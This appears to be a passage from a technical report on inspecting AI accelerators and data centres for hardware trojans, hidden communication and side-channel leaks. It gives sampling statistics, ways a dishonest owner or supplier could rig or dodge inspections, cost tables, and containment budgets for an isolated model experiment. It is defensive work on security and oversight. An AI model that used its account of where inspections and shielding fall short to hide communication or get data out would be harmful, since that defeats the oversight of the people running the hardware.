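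Examiners therefore have to decide how few altered devices they need to be able to detect. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans for the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough of them to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. An inspector in a rival's data centre can do the same. If a forbidden training run would need hidden links on 1,000 of 10,000 accelerators, inspecting 29 would probably expose it. Sampling offers almost no protection against someone who wants to steal an encryption key, because they may need to alter only one device.

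American nuclear laboratories do a simple check on nearly every item and a more demanding one on a sample. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes the practice at Los Alamos. For items outside one vault, staff confirm that every item is present and that any tamper-indicating seal is intact. They then measure a random sample of the items that have no seal. For the most sensitive category of material, the sample must give 95% confidence that no more than 3% of items are defective, which requires measuring up to 99 items. For less sensitive categories, the limits are 5% and 10%, which require up to 59 and 29 items.

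The chance of finding altered hardware also depends on whether examiners sample individual accelerators or whole racks. Suppose an attacker has altered all 72 accelerators in one of a data centre's 139 racks. Examiners who pick 299 accelerators at random from the whole centre have an 89% chance of including at least one altered accelerator. If they save effort by picking four complete racks at random, they examine nearly as many accelerators (288), but the chance falls to 3%.

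### What makes a sample valid

The formula holds only if every device has the same chance of selection. The International Plant Protection Convention distinguishes random sampling from convenience sampling, such as picking the trays nearest the door, and from haphazard sampling, in which an inspector picks items without a system and may be biased without noticing. Inspectors can also target the machines that look most suspicious. This may be the best way to find hidden functionality, but they then can't use a clean result to estimate a percentage for the rest of the fleet.

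A buyer should draw the sample after delivery and tell the supplier nothing in advance. A supplier that knew which machines the buyer would open could make sure those were clean.

Rivals also need a way to choose the sample at random that neither can rig. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a method for auditing private datasets that would also suit hardware. The owner first commits to a complete list of items by registering their hashes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that neither side controls publishes a random number, which determines the sample. For hardware, the list would contain each accelerator's serial number and the public half of its built-in key.

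An owner who can repeat the random draw in secret will show inspectors only the most favourable sample. Karamuk and colleagues consider 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100. An honest draw misses all ten 35% of the time. If the owner can secretly make five draws and choose among them, the chance of getting a sample with no bad items rises to 88%. The researchers' method makes repeated draws visible, but it can't detect an item that the owner left off the list, so inspectors of a data centre still have to count the machines in person.

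The sample also has to represent the machines that the owner uses. Someone has to guard the whole delivery from when the sample is drawn until installation, or an intruder could alter a machine that wasn't selected. Examiners should check an accelerator's built-in key before they open it, because they can't use the key to confirm the chip's identity after taking it apart.

Repairs made after the inspection gradually put its result out of date. If the owner replaces 5% of 10,000 accelerators in a year, 500 of the devices in use were never covered by a sample. Smaller batches need proportionally larger samples. If 1% of those 500 devices were altered, an inspector would have to check 225 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is cheaper to order the spares with the original delivery, sample from the whole delivery, and lock the spares up until they are needed.

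The workshop notes *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggest slipping deliberately altered chips into the sample to catch examiners who don't look properly. This would also measure how often examiners recognise an alteration, so there would be no need to use the rate from Bochum. The notes also point out that when buyers do their own sampling, the result may satisfy them, but other parties have no reason to believe it, since the buyer and the manufacturer could be working together.

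### What the checks cost

Laboratories and survey firms usually quote a price for each job, so the table gives rough planning estimates rather than market prices. It assumes hourly rates of $150 for a skilled examiner, $200 for an X-ray machine and $300 for a 61-beam electron microscope.

| Check | Assumed time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray of one compute tray | Half a day, two people | $2,000 |
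| Full physical inspection of one tray, including the X-ray | 3 days, two people | $8,000 |
| Radio survey of one server | 1 week, two people | $12,000 |
| Firmware audit of one kind of device | 10 weeks, two people | $120,000 |
| Imaging the transistor layer of one Rubin GPU | 24 days of microscope time | $170,000 |
| Small shielded room | Depends on size and openings | $200,000 |

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the one for the shielded room is the least certain. But imaging one GPU costs as much as X-raying 85 trays, and no plausible change in hourly rates would make it cheaper than X-raying one tray.

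The imaging estimate also leaves out the cost of checking what the software flags. Inspecting one GPU is expected to produce about 2.5 million false alarms, and checking them at a minute each would cost another $6 million.

Imaging three GPUs could avoid most of that expense, because dust rarely lands on the same cell on more than one chip. If one cell in 4,000 raises a false alarm at random, only about 1,900 cells would do so on at least two of the three chips, and an engineer could check those in four days. This method works only if at least two of the chips share the trojan. It would also fail if the software made the same mistake on every chip, for example with a type of cell that is hard to photograph.

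### The cost of shielding eight racks

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the best published figure for the cost of limiting leaks. It estimates that the parts for shielding and monitoring eight racks cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the value of the hardware at $4 million per rack.

The range is wide mainly because of the power filters. Manufacturers now make most of them to order by hand, but the estimate assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide, so the first site to install the system would probably pay more. The steel is a minor expense, at $310 to $445 for the whole enclosure before cutting and assembly.

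The estimate is labeled a work in progress and covers only the cost of parts, not the guards who protect the barriers or the inspectors who look for hidden devices. Dismantling a sample of ten racks would destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time.

It also seems to assume that the racks run finished models rather than train new ones. Training needs hundreds of fast optical links between groups of racks, and converting the signal on each link to electricity and back to light would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. Even 1% of the price of eight racks is $320,000, more than twice the top of the range.

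### One server for an isolated experiment

A laboratory that wants to run one model on one server with eight accelerators would pay roughly $570,000 to $680,000 for the server in the United States. This estimate is based on Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, which reports Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. NVIDIA's largest customers expect to pay over 15% more from early 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*. A 15% increase would bring the server to between $650,000 and $780,000.

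The laboratory can pick the server at random from a reseller's stock at almost no cost. If the reseller has 20 servers and an attacker has altered one, the laboratory has a 5% chance of picking the altered one. The table lists the other purchases in order of priority. Its price for the physical inspection is for two trays, because the server is larger than one tray.

| Order | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
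| 1 | Shielded room with a battery and a water tank | $220,000 |
| 2 | Radio survey, including a test of the room | $12,000 |
| 3 | Physical inspection of the server | $16,000 |
| 4 | Reading the firmware and comparing it with the makers' files | $12,000 |
| 5 | Destroying the drives afterwards | $10,000 |
| | **Total** | **$270,000** |

With the server, the experiment costs about $1 million.

The shielded room comes first because it works against every kind of hidden function, including a trojan that no examiner could find. The survey team should test the room by running a transmitter of known strength inside and measuring how much of the signal gets out. The physical inspection and the firmware check are cheap enough to do anyway, and they protect the laboratory if the room leaks.

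This budget buys almost no evidence about the chips themselves. The laboratory could buy a second server and have one of its accelerators imaged, but that would nearly double the cost and could reveal a trojan in the first server only if the second had it too. As long as the room blocks hidden communication, the money is better spent elsewhere.

The remaining risk is that data leaves after the experiment. Drives keep data without power, and so does the flash memory that stores firmware on the boards. Anyone worried that a hidden function has stored a message there would have to lock up or destroy the whole server, which costs more than all the checks combined.

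### A centre of 10,000 accelerators

A rack holds 72 accelerators, so 10,000 accelerators fill 139 racks with 2,500 compute trays. At $4 million each, the racks are worth $556 million.

Destroying 299 of these accelerators, or 3% of the fleet, would cost about $16.6 million. That assumes a price per accelerator that is roughly right for a Blackwell Ultra rack, but *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports analysts' estimates of $6 million to $9 million for a Rubin rack and about $21 million for its successor, Rubin Ultra. The investment firm Bernstein puts a Rubin rack at $9.1 million, including about $55,000 for each GPU, according to *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜). At Bernstein's prices, an owner who could replace only the destroyed GPUs would pay about $16.4 million, but counting each accelerator's full share of the rack raises the loss to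 $38 million.

Imaging the 299 chips would cost far more than replacing them. At $170,000 per chip, the imaging would cost $51 million and occupy one microscope for 20 years. For $20 million, the owner could instead give all 2,500 trays a full physical inspection and then use them. The table shows a cheaper programme.

| Order | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts to shield and monitor 18 groups of racks, at $150,000 each | $2.7 million |
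| 2 | Four guards on duty at all times for a year, at $50 an hour | $1.8 million |
| 3 | Firmware audits of ten kinds of device | $1.2 million |
| 4 | X-ray of every compute tray | $5.0 million |
| 5 | The rest of the physical inspection for 299 random trays | $1.8 million |
| 6 | Destroying and imaging three accelerators | $0.7 million |
| | **Total** | **$13.2 million** |

This is about 2.4% of the value of the fleet, or 1% at Bernstein's price for Rubin. It doesn't include installing the shielding or inspecting the switches, power shelves and cooling equipment.

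The owner should first limit the speed of the declared network connections, which costs little. A company that must keep a fast connection open for customers should prioritize monitoring outgoing traffic and auditing firmware over shielding.

Firmware comes before the physical searches because altering it is one of the more plausible ways to hide communication functionality, and once the auditors have approved a version, attestation can automatically check for that version on most devices. The X-rays cover every tray because someone who intercepts a shipment may alter only one. Chip imaging comes last and covers three accelerators. A trojan in the masks used for all the chips would be in all three, so a larger sample would add little.

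If the owner had another $13 million, it could physically inspect the remaining 2,201 trays. That seems a better use of the money than destroying more accelerators, because it would check the whole fleet for added parts and leave the machines in working order.

Neither budget gives much protection against a trojan in a few selected chips. A sample of three accelerators has a 3% chance of including an altered chip if 1% of the fleet is altered, and a 0.03% chance if only one chip is. Even the full sample of 299 would have only a 3% chance of including a single altered chip.

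For those cases the owner has to rely on the barriers. If each of the 18 enclosures limited leaks to 5 kilobits per second, the whole centre could leak 90 kilobits per second. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take 2.8 years to get out, but an encryption key would still get out almost at once.
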